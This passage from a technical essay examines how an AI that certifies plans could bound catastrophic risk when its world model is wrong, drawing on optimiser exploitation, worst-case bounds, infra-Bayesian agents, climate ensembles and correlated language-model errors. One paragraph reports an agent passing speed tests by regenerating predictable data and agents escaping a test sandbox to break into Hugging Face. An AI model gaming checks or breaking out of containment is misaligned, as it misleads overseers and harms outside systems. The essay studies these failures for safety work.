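More searching helped at first, then made the plans worse. The plan succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though its predicted results kept improving. On average, 85% of a predicted difference between two plans appeared in their actual results after 10 rounds, but only 44% did after 20, so the planner was by then choosing mostly on the basis of model error.

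The researchers traced the fault to the training data, in which the recorded positions moved half as far as the images showed. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, and the search chose actions that were too large. With the records corrected, the planner later lost 5% of the problems it had solved, down from 52%.

The model's own scores separated successful plans from failed ones about as well as a coin toss. A separate network, which checked whether the planned actions matched the predicted movement, raised the final success rate from 39% to 76%. Some independent checks can therefore reduce the problem even when the model is imperfect. Shorter searches and a second attempt raised success further, to 88%, but a catastrophe may leave no opportunity for a second attempt.

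Search doesn't always do this much damage. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had already solved, while the other six lost 8% or less. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that several planners overestimated their rewards by nearly the same amount. It found no sign that adding a gradient-based optimiser, which follows the slope of the predicted reward, exploited the model more than random sampling did.

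A mathematical result suggests that exploitable errors in a world model are hard to remove entirely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) considers a model and a real environment with finitely many states, and a large, continuous set of strategies. Unless the model ranks every pair of strategies correctly or rates all strategies the same, there is some pair in which the strategy that scores higher in the model does worse in reality.

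Such a reversal may be too small to matter, so the paper also gives a condition that limits its size. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, measured by total variation, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. Over an effective horizon of $H$ steps, the model and reality can't disagree about two strategies by more than $\varepsilon$ each if

$$\Delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{H^2}.$$

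For 100 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the error must be at most 1 in 10,000 for every state and action, including those that testers never sampled. Finding no errors in a sample only bounds how often they occur, so it can't show that the error is this small everywhere.

### Indifferent and optimising systems

Climate models also contain errors, but no search selects the outcomes that they get wrong. If a model leaves out a process that could make an ice sheet collapse, its forecast may be badly wrong, but the omission has no effect on whether the ice sheet collapses.

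The danger law can show how much this matters. Suppose a mechanism missing from the model causes a loss $L$ whenever something triggers it. If real use is as random as the test, the mechanism comes up with probability $r$, and the expected loss per use is

$$L \times r \times (1-r)^N.$$

This expected loss is less than $L/(eN)$ for any $r$, where $e$ is about 2.72, so after a test of 40 cases it is below 1% of $L$. An optimising system that always finds the mechanism has an expected loss of $L(1-r)^N$, which is $1/r$ times as large. If random use triggers the mechanism once in a million cases, a test of 10,000 cases would almost certainly miss it, and the optimising system's expected loss would be nearly $L$.

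This contrast applies to the physical climate, but not to every use of climate models. Policymakers who compared thousands of emissions plans and chose the cheapest one that a model rated safe would also tend to pick plans that the model wrongly rated safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* notes a related problem in economics, the Lucas critique. A policy based on an estimated model can fail because people change their behaviour in response to the policy.

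Methods from climate science may therefore need changes before a certifying AI can use them. A climate scientist can ask how large a model's errors usually are, but a certifying AI also has to ask how large they are for the plans that another system has selected. Average accuracy may be a poor guide to those errors. Even if the planning system has no hostile intent, ordinary pressure to find cheap or effective plans can lead it to select ones where the model's errors are large.

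### Whether a model can certify its own match to reality

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is generally impossible to prove a world model accurate in an open and changing world. A proof can cover every situation that the model represents, but reasoning within the model can't show whether it leaves out something important. Adding more detail doesn't solve the problem, because the larger model may also leave out something important.

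Real-world testing doesn't rely on the world model, but it can't cover every possible condition. There are too many, some are too dangerous to create, and they change, partly in response to the system itself. Adding automated reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all rely on the same incomplete description of the world.

Krentsel and colleagues give examples of AI agents exploiting such gaps. An agent that had to speed up a data store reported a sixfold improvement and passed every correctness test. The test data were predictable, so the agent had regenerated the values when needed instead of storing them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an environment its designers had assumed was isolated. They exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A valid proof of safety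 that assumed isolation would have reached a false conclusion.

The argument has an exception for bounded settings. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and each pair has an exact required output. If the circuit follows fixed rules of logic, a model can include every relevant case, and engineers can certify that nothing is missing. Checking a proof in a formal system of mathematics is similar, because the system's rules define everything that matters.

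Even for the adder, the certificate covers only the arithmetic. Timing, power use and behaviour at high temperature would each need a further model, which could also have gaps. Parts of a grid controller's software may be simple enough to certify this way, but the behaviour of a transformer in a heatwave is not.

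## Worst-case bounds over a set of models near the estimated one

An engineer may accept that a grid model is wrong but believe that it isn't very wrong. A certifying AI can build that belief into its bound by reporting the highest harm probability under any distribution within a stated distance of the model:

$$\text{bound} = \max_{Q:\ \text{dist}(Q,P)\,\le\, r} Q(H).$$

Here $P$ is the model, $H$ is the harm and $r$ is the radius of the set. The bound is valid if the real process lies within that radius, even if nobody knows which member of the set it is. The calculation needs no prior over the alternatives, but the result depends heavily on the choice of distance and radius.

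### What the radius does to a small probability

The simplest distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the model assigns the harm a probability of $p$, and the truth is within $\varepsilon$ of the model, the true probability is at most $p + \varepsilon$. Moving $\varepsilon$ of probability from harmless outcomes to harmful ones gives a distribution in the set that reaches this bound. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a model probability of one in a million gives a bound of 1.0001%, and one in a billion gives 1.0000001%. The bound can't fall below $\varepsilon$, just as the software expert's bound couldn't fall below the expert's remaining doubt.

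KL divergence gives a tighter bound for the same purpose. Suppose we want to raise the harm's probability from $p$ to $q$ while moving as little as possible from the model. The cheapest way is to multiply the probability of every harmful outcome by $q/p$ and that of every harmless outcome by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Any other change adds to the divergence. With a radius of $\eta$ nats, the bound is therefore the value of $q$ above $p$ that solves

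$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \eta.$$

A computer can solve this at once by trial and error. Some results are:

| Radius $\eta$ (nats) | Bound if the model gives 1 in a million | Bound if the model gives 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.001 | 2.3 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 8 in a million | 1.6 in a million |

At a radius of 0.1, making the model's probability of catastrophe a thousand times smaller reduces the bound by less than half. When $p$ is much smaller than $q$, the equation is roughly $q\,[\ln(q/p) - 1] = \eta$, so the model's probability affects the bound only through its logarithm. To keep the bound at one in a million when the model's probability is one in a billion, the radius $\eta$ must be no more than about $6 \times 10^{-6}$.

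For scale, a coin that lands heads 72% of the time is about 0.1 nats from a fair coin, and one that is $6 \times 10^{-6}$ nats away lands heads about 50.17% of the time.

The method can give a valid bound in the heavy-tailed example, where the posterior settled on a normal distribution that gave harm a probability of 4 in a billion when the true probability was 1.1 in 1,000. The true distribution was about 0.19 nats from that normal, so a radius of 0.2 nats would have included it. The bound would then have been about 1.4%, which is valid but about 13 times the true probability. If harm began at 100 instead of 10, the normal would give it a probability below $10^{-700}$, but the bound would be about 1 in 8,000, still above the true probability of 1 in a million.

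KL divergence is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that can really happen, so no finite radius includes the true distribution. For example, a grid model without relays assigns zero probability to a relay tripping. Designers can partly avoid this problem by comparing distributions only over whether a blackout occurs, since the model usually assigns a blackout a nonzero probability. Total variation stays finite in these cases, but it gives much looser bounds. Every distribution within 0.1 nats of the model is also within about 0.22 in total variation, and a total-variation bound with that radius would be 22% instead of 1.2%.

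### Reweighting simulations to find the worst case

Banks have a similar problem when they measure the risk of a portfolio with an imperfect market model. Glasserman and Xu (2014), in *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, start from a baseline model and find the largest error that a deviation from it of limited size could cause. Xu (2013), in *Financial Portfolio Risk Management*, explains the method in detail. If $V$ is the loss in a scenario, the worst distribution within a given KL radius of the baseline multiplies the baseline probability of each scenario by a factor proportional to $e^{\theta V}$. A larger radius allows a larger $\theta$, which shifts more probability towards the worst losses. If $V$ is 1 when harm occurs and 0 otherwise, the resulting bound is the same as the one from the equation for $q$.

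Analysts can compute the worst case by running their usual simulation once and reweighting the runs, which takes almost no extra computation. The reweighted runs also show where the model is most vulnerable. In an example about loan defaults, Xu re-estimated the baseline model's parameters from the worst case. The adjusted baseline didn't reproduce the full danger, because the worst case also changed how defaults depended on one another.

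Xu describes model error as the work of a malicious adversary with a limited budget, who puts the error where it does the most damage. This description suits a certifying AI that has to check plans from an optimising system, because such a system can find a model's errors without any malice. It may seem too pessimistic for a market or the weather.

If the model's probability of harm is one in a million, 10,000 simulated runs will almost certainly include no harm, and in that case reweighting them gives a probability of zero. Analysts would need to calculate the model's probability another way. The KL version also requires that the probability of large losses fall off at least exponentially. For heavier tails, Xu uses a related distance called alpha-divergence, and *Non-Parametric Robust Model Risk Measurement with Path-Dependent Loss Functions* (2019) extends the approach to a family of distances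 known as f-divergences.

### Sets defined by assumptions

A distance ball treats every small departure from the model as possible, including ones that engineers can rule out. In *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010) instead define the set by what is known. It contains every combination of a system and a distribution of inputs that fits the physical laws, data and expert judgement. They compute the lowest and highest failure probabilities in that set, then certify the system if the highest is below the agreed threshold and "de-certify" it if the lowest is above the threshold. Otherwise, the result is "cannot decide".

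As a simple example of the optimisation, suppose we know only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and has an average of $m$, and we want the highest possible probability that it reaches a threshold $a$ above $m$. The worst distribution puts as much probability as possible at $a$ and the rest at 0, since any value above $a$ would raise the average more than necessary. The highest probability is therefore $m/a$. If the average is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.5, the bound is 20%.

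Owhadi and colleagues also worked through a laboratory case, in which a steel ball less than 2 mm wide strikes a steel plate at more than 2 km per second. They counted it as a failure if the ball didn't go through. Plate thickness, angle and speed varied independently within known ranges, and the average area of the hole was between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres. The bound on the failure probability fell as they added information:

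| Information used | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| Average hole size, and how far each input can change it, using a standard inequality | 66.4% |
| The same information, used optimally | 43.7% |
| The formula for hole size as well | 37.9% |
| The formula, and the median speed | 30.0% |
| The formula, and a fixed angle of 30 degrees | 28.0% |
| The formula, and the full distribution of inputs | 3.8% |

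The drop from 66.4% to 43.7% came from better mathematics, but the later reductions came from knowing or assuming more. Owhadi and colleagues stress that 28.0% is the best possible bound for the information used, so the gap between it and 3.8% is not a weakness of the method. Lowering the bound requires learning more about the system.

The worst case can show what further information would be useful. For the bound of 37.9%, the worst case was a 62.1% chance of the thinnest plate and a 37.9% chance of the thickest, with the ball travelling just too slowly to pierce the thickest. Better information about thickness would therefore probably lower the bound, but reducing the maximum angle would not. An experiment can also prove that an assumption was false, by producing a result that no model in the set allows.

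These bounds are far above the levels that safety engineers often need. Owhadi and colleagues cite an aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. In the simple example with a threshold of 0.5, a bound that low requires the average to be at most one in two billion. A few known averages and ranges seldom justify such a low bound, so engineers also need assumptions about tails or independence, which are hard to check.

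### Credal sets and partial hypotheses

The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a closed, convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. A convex set includes every mixture of its members. The statistician Peter Walley later built a general theory of imprecise probability on such sets. Both kinds of distance ball are credal sets. So is the set of all joint distributions in which each transformer fails with probability 1 in 1,000, however the failures are related. In that set, the probability that both fail can be as low as 0 or as high as 1 in 1,000. A person with this credal set keeps the whole range instead of averaging over the possibilities to get one number, as a Bayesian would.

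Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, extends this idea to learning. A hypothesis doesn't have to describe the whole world. One hypothesis might be that a transformer below its rated temperature fails on at most 1 day in 1,000, which leaves demand, prices and the weather unspecified. The hypothesis includes every distribution consistent with that claim, and the agent judges a plan by its lowest expected reward across those distributions.

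Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* how an infra-Bayesian agent combines and updates its beliefs. The agent takes a weighted average of hypotheses when it has good grounds for assigning them probabilities. Otherwise, it pools the members of those hypotheses into one set and plans for the worst case in that set.

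An agent that updates each distribution separately, as in Bayesian learning, could abandon a plan that it had been right to choose, because the worst distribution for the plan as a whole may differ from the worst one after an observation. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by carrying forward the expected reward, under each distribution, from the possibilities that didn't occur.

Partial hypotheses weaken the realizability assumption. At least one hypothesis on the list has to hold for the true process, but the process itself no longer has to be on the list.

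### What the learning guarantees assume

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this kind of learning in bandit problems. Each arm has a fixed credal set that the agent doesn't know, and in each round an adversary picks any distribution from the set. The natural standard of comparison is the reward that the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the sets:

$$V^* = \max_{\text{arms}}\ \min_{\text{distributions allowed}}\ (\text{expected reward}).$$

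Regret after $T$ rounds is $T V^*$ minus the agent's total expected reward. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy found an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee requires that the true partial hypothesis be in a known class and that rewards have a limited range. It also compares the agent only with $V^*$, the reward that can be assured under the true hypothesis. If that hypothesis is vague, $V^*$ is low and the guarantee is easy to meet. The greatest difficulty for a certifying AI is that a bandit problem always has another round. An agent can make serious mistakes early on and still satisfy a $\sqrt{T}$ bound, but after a catastrophe there may be no later rounds in which to make up the loss.

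Computing the best choice can also be hard. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for one special case, with regret of about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. In this case, the available actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The algorithm records which average outcomes seem possible and extends that record when observations fall outside it. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a weaker bound of about $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved it.

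Small changes to this case make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless P equals NP. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is discouraging for risk bounds, because the probabilities over a finite list of outcomes naturally form a simplex. The hardness applies to the general problem as it grows, so particular grid problems may still be easy. For example, known methods for adversarial bandits are efficient when the list of possible actions is short.

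### The trap bandit experiments

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian agents on a bandit problem with a trap. One of two arms paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted about 100 pulls. The Bayesian agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse case without assigning one.

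| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, but it avoided the damage that a badly wrong prior caused. In mostly safe worlds, it gave up nearly all the extra reward from the better arm. On these figures, avoiding a 1.5% chance of catastrophe would be worth that sacrifice only if the loss from a catastrophe exceeded about 2,600. In the experiment, that loss was 1,000. Many people would make such a sacrifice to prevent an irreversible disaster, but not in a routine decision about a gas plant.

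The experiment tested only the case where a known danger is given the wrong probability. Both kinds of agent had the trap among their hypotheses, so the result doesn't show what happens when no hypothesis includes the danger. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept, limited to small sets of hypotheses and to problems in which each choice is independent of the others.

### Choosing the radius

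A serious objection to distance balls is that data can't justify a radius small enough to be useful. Suppose the model gives a harm a probability of one in a billion, and the truth is one in a million. Each trial favours the truth by about $6 \times 10^{-6}$ nats on average, so it takes about 1.2 million trials to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. Testing for the harm directly would take about three million trials in which it doesn't occur. Evidence for a radius this small is therefore about as hard to collect as direct evidence of safety, and neither is available for an unprecedented catastrophe.

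Xu calculates the worst case for many radii instead of fixing one in advance. Engineers can then see how much model error they would have to rule out to keep the risk below the threshold. For a model result of one in a billion and a threshold of one in a million, an error of $6 \times 10^{-6}$ nats is enough to reach the threshold, and few people would claim to know a grid that accurately. The calculation doesn't show which radius is right, but records of how far earlier models missed could suggest a typical one, at least for quantities that somebody later measured.

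Physical limits can tighten the bound more than a small radius can. A battery that stores 10 megawatt-hours can't release 20, however wrong the model of its controller is. If a harm requires 20, the worst-case probability that the battery alone causes it is zero for any radius. Xu's method can also require every alternative to match known averages, which removes some of the worst distributions from the set. These constraints need evidence too, but a conservation law or a measured capacity is much easier to defend than a general claim about the distance between a model and the world.

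### When the truth lies outside the set

A set that includes every model gives a vacuous bound, so any useful set leaves something out. Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are only as good as the assumptions, since physical laws may be applied outside their range, experiments may go wrong and experts may be mistaken. They recommend testing how sensitive the bound is to each assumption and putting the most effort into checking those that affect it most. This testing may miss unstated assumptions, such as the independence of two failures.

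Partial hypotheses offer some protection, because a statement that claims less is more likely to be true. The claim about transformers below their rated temperature still holds if the model of demand is wrong or traders start to outguess the forecasts, either of which would make a complete model false. But the partial hypothesis can't support a bound on blackouts unless the certifying AI also knows how often transformers exceed that temperature and what else can cause a blackout. Each added claim lowers the bound but could itself be false.

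This seems better than a list of complete models, since designers can choose to rely only on the claims they can defend. It works best for harms that depend on a well-understood bottleneck, such as a limited supply of energy, and helps much less with harms that could arise in many unrelated ways.

### Whether worst cases forbid every action

The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap experiment could retreat to an arm that it knew was harmless. A certifying AI often has no such option, and a single threshold may rule out inaction along with everything else. Comparing an action with inaction can avoid this. Suppose the chance of an extreme heatwave today is somewhere between 0 and 1%, and such a heatwave would black out the grid whatever the operators did. Otherwise, switching off the gas plant causes a blackout with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and leaving it on causes none. The worst-case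 probability is about 1.001% with the plant off and 1% with it on, so a threshold of 1 in 1,000 would block both. But under every distribution in the set, switching off adds at most 1 in 100,000. The useful quantity is the largest difference between the two choices under a single distribution:

$$\max_{Q}\,\big[\,Q(H \mid \text{act}) - Q(H \mid \text{do nothing})\,\big].$$

The comparison removes only the doubts that affect both choices equally. If the set also includes a model in which a faulty relay trips half the time when the plant goes off, the largest difference between the choices is about 0.5, and the certifying AI will still block the action. That is reasonable if engineers have evidence of a relay fault. But if the set includes, for every new action, a model in which that action causes a disaster, the AI will block every new action. The comparison makes worst-case bounds less restrictive,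 but someone must still decide which dangers are plausible enough to include.

When each choice is better under some distributions and worse under others, the certifying AI can refer the decision to a person, much as Owhadi and colleagues allow the answer "cannot decide". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses a related game in which an AI can act, defer to a human or do nothing. The paper proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the AI will remain under human supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants. The AI in that game is uncertain about preferences rather than physical risks, but in both cases a single best estimate would hide the reason for deferring. Referral is most useful when the person can gather more evidence or change the plan,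 since people may know no more than the AI about a harm that has never happened.

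## What the spread of climate model ensembles measures

To set a radius for a worst-case bound, a certifying AI needs to estimate how wrong its world model is. To gauge this kind of error, climate scientists run a collection of models, called an ensemble, on the same question and treat the spread of the answers as a guide to how far off those answers may be.

### Why there are many climate models

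A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells, often about 100 km across, and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. A cloud is much smaller than a cell, so the model can't simulate it directly. Instead, it uses an approximate formula that might estimate cloud cover from a cell's average temperature and humidity. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, explain that some of the approximate formulas in climate models rest on well-established theory, while those for clouds and turbulence remain very uncertain. Modelling groups choose different formulas, so this uncertainty is structural.

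The best-known ensembles come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which coordinates experiments that separate groups run on their own models. Its rounds include CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6, and it now offers more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes. Institutes take part if they have the resources and the interest, and nobody chose the models to represent the range of possible ones. Climate scientists therefore call the result an "ensemble of opportunity".

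Researchers can also systematically vary the uncertain parameters of a single model, but every version has the same structure. Such ensembles tend to be too narrow, and observations of today's climate often fall well outside them. Researchers measure chance variation by running one model many times from slightly different starting weather.

### Two readings of the spread

Suppose each model's answer is the truth plus an independent error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The models are then scattered around the truth, and the error of their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of models. *On the meaning of independence in climate science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) shows how strong this assumption is by applying it to climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. With 19 CMIP3 models, it gives a 95% confidence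 interval of 3.2 ± 0.3 °C. Under this assumption, adding enough models would make the average almost exact, even if nobody learned anything new about the climate.

The alternative is to treat the truth as exchangeable with the models, meaning that statistically it looks like one more member of the ensemble. Annan's 2010 blog post *reliability of ipcc ar4 cmip3 ensemble* explains how this could happen. Modellers' choices reflect their uncertain beliefs about the climate, and if that uncertainty matches their actual errors, reality will fall at a typical place in the models' range.

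Under this reading, 19 models divide the line of possible answers into 20 segments, and the truth is equally likely to lie in any of them. The two end segments are outside the models' range, so the truth has a 10% chance of lying outside it, and the full CMIP3 range of 2.1–4.4 °C is a 90% interval. Adding models shows the shape of the distribution more clearly but doesn't make it narrower.

The evidence mostly favours exchangeability. If the models were scattered around the truth, their average should approach the observations as the ensemble grows, but Annan and Hargreaves report that a bias persists. Annan also tested exchangeability directly with a rank histogram, which ranks the observed value among the models' values at each place on the map. If reality resembles another model, every rank should be about equally common. For temperature, rainfall and air pressure, the ranks were close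 to evenly distributed, and the ensemble was, if anything, slightly too broad.

*Understanding the Distribution of Multimodel Ensembles* found that exchangeability was also the better assumption for the newer CMIP5 models, except for large-scale averages. It suggests that these are an exception because modellers adjust their models to match them. Power grid models fitted to the same records could likewise cluster around the truth for ordinary demand, while their errors about a blackout followed a different pattern.

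These tests use today's climate, which modellers could consult while building their models. Annan acknowledges that the tests don't show that the models' predictions are good. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a finding that how well a model reproduces the past is only weakly related to how much change it projects.

### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

Shared errors limit what extra models can add. Suppose each model's error has an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, divided by $N^2$:

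$$\frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With $n$ independent models, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. The ensemble is therefore worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With $\rho = 0.3$, 30 models are worth about 3.1, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

The same assumptions show what the spread measures. We can split each error into a part common to all the models, with variance $\rho\sigma^2$, and a part specific to each model, with variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The models differ from one another only in the specific part. In a large ensemble, averaging removes that part and leaves the common one, so the typical error of the average is $\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$ times the spread:

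| Error correlation $\rho$ | Most independent models the ensemble can be worth | Typical error of the average, compared with the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.33 times |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.65 times |
| 0.5 | 2 | equal |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3 times |

The middle row is the exchangeable case, in which the truth is a draw from the same distribution as the models. Every model's error is then measured against that same draw, so any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. An ensemble can therefore be equivalent to only two independent models even when its spread is the right size. If the correlation is above 0.5, the spread understates the error.

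Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, compared 24 CMIP3 models with observations of 35 quantities. For most quantities, the average correlation between two models' error maps was between 0.2 and 0.6. One of their methods gave an estimate of three to four effective models. This method counts distinct patterns of error, so it gives higher figures than the formula above. If every correlation were 0.5, it would give 3.6 effective models, while the formula would give 1.9.

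After Pennell and Reichler removed the error pattern the models shared, the estimate rose to between 7.5 and 9. Annan and Hargreaves object to treating such a number as a count of independent estimates scattered around the truth. If it were, eight estimates would all fall on the same side of the truth only 1 time in 128, so the CMIP3 range would be a 99% interval for climate sensitivity. They consider this unrealistic given the limitations that all climate models share.

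### Shared code and tests that shared errors can pass

In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) attribute these correlations to modelling groups reading the same literature, checking their models against the same data and sometimes using the same code. Katzenberger and colleagues report that American, British, Canadian and Norwegian models share a method of calculating how radiation passes through clouds. Abramowitz and colleagues cite a finding that sharing even one component, such as the ocean or sea ice, makes two models' results measurably more alike.

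Accurate models should agree about processes that observations have settled, so independence matters mainly for the processes still in doubt. Comparing outputs can't always show whether models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake.

Abramowitz and colleagues recommend testing any method of combining models on data that weren't used to design it. Because the climate of 2100 can't be observed yet, researchers remove each model from the ensemble in turn and treat its output as reality. They then adjust the remaining models using only the removed model's "past", and check whether the adjustment improves the prediction of its "future".

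This test can expose a bad method. In one case, researchers chose the subset of models that best matched average temperatures from 1956 to 2013, and this also improved predictions up to 2100. When they chose models by their warming trend instead, the improvement disappeared in the later period. But if every model lacks the same process, the model standing in for reality lacks it too, so the test can't reveal the omission. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore call success in the test necessary but not sufficient.

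A certifying AI could run this test on its world models, and a method's failure would be a good reason to reject it. But if all the models treated transformer failures as independent, every round of the test would take place in a simulated world where they were independent.

### The discrepancy term

Statisticians can also put the model's structural error into the equations. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a general method in 2001, and Jonathan Rougier developed a version for climate prediction. In a simple form,

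$$\text{reality} = f(\theta^*) + \delta,$$

where $f$ is the model, $\theta^*$ is its best parameter setting and $\delta$ is the discrepancy, the error that remains even at that setting. Observations add a measurement error. If modellers leave out $\delta$, fitting the model to data can push the parameters to wrong values that compensate for the missing mechanism.

Suppose a certifying AI predicts that a transformer will peak at 92 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C from uncertain parameters, and that damage begins at 110 °C. If both the parameter uncertainty and the discrepancy follow normal distributions centred on zero, their variances add:

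| Standard deviation of the discrepancy | Probability of exceeding 110 °C |
|---|---|
| 0 °C | 1 in a billion |
| 3 °C | 1 in 90,000 |
| 4 °C | 1 in 6,300 |
| 6 °C | 1 in 270 |

The estimated risk now depends mostly on the choice of discrepancy. Measurements on mild days could help with that choice, but they may provide little information about a mechanism that begins only in extreme heat. A normal distribution may also understate the probability of large errors, as it did for the heavy-tailed quantity.

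The UK's official climate projections of 2009 used this approach. The Met Office ran hundreds of variants of its own model and used about a dozen models from other groups to estimate the discrepancy. It treated each outside model as if it were reality, found the variants that matched it best, and took the remaining differences as examples of structural error.

This method uses the distance between models to estimate the distance between a model and reality. Under the earlier assumptions, two models typically differ by $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, while a model differs from reality by $\sigma$. The two distances are equal when $\rho$ is 0.5, and for today's climate, observations lie about as far from the models as the models lie from one another. If $\rho$ were 0.77, the method would underestimate a model's distance from reality by about a third. The Met Office's scientists acknowledged that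 their method couldn't detect errors common to all the models.

### Whether agreement confirms a prediction

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2011 that agreement among climate models doesn't by itself show that a prediction is likely to be true, because nobody has established that the ensemble meets the conditions for such an inference. Bayes' rule shows one of those conditions. Agreement multiplies the odds of a prediction $H$ by

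$$\frac{P(\text{models agree on } H \mid H \text{ is true})}{P(\text{models agree on } H \mid H \text{ is false})}.$$

Suppose the models would agree on a prediction 90% of the time if it were true. If they would agree on a false prediction only 1% of the time, their agreement multiplies the odds that the prediction is true by 90. If a shared error would make them agree on a false prediction 60% of the time, their agreement multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

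Elisabeth Lloyd has replied that other evidence supports what the models agree on. Climate models share a core of greenhouse physics, which laboratory measurements and observations support separately. This is a good defence of the prediction that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but it offers much less support for local details or for a mechanism that the models leave out.

In a related criticism of the 2009 projections, Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and co-authors argued that how much models differ from each other is a poor guide to how much they differ from the real world, and that the projections were too detailed to trust. They also gave mathematical examples in which a slightly wrong model produced very misleading probabilities. Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that such examples don't show that climate projections generally fail in this way, partly because many projections concern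 long-run averages rather than the exact state of the system at one moment. The reply seems fair for broad averages, but the probability of a rare blackout can depend on the kind of small structural error that Frigg and colleagues described.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers might try to build an ensemble of certifying AIs from different companies' language models. How much this would help depends on how often those models make the same mistakes.

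Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. In one set of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a link.

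Random choice is a lenient baseline, because all models tend to make some of the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one, comparing how often each pair of models gives the same wrong answer with how often other models do so on the same question. This helps identify pairs that are unusually alike, but mistakes common to all models matter just as much for a certifying AI, because no member of the ensemble would catch them.

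Forecasting gives a more direct estimate of $\rho$. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers might have been in the training data. Correlations between human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and any number of similar models would be equivalent to at most 1.3. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, since an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

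The figures are lower on other tasks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 practical calculations and compared their patterns of answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest correlation, 0.65, while most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlations with the others were between 0.38 and 0.54. These figures include correct answers, so they measure shared mistakes less directly. Newer models have since replaced the models in all these measurements, and the result on accuracy gives no reason to expect their errors to be less alike.

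Suppose each of two certifying AIs wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both approve a dangerous action 0.25% of the time. With correlation $\rho$, the figure is

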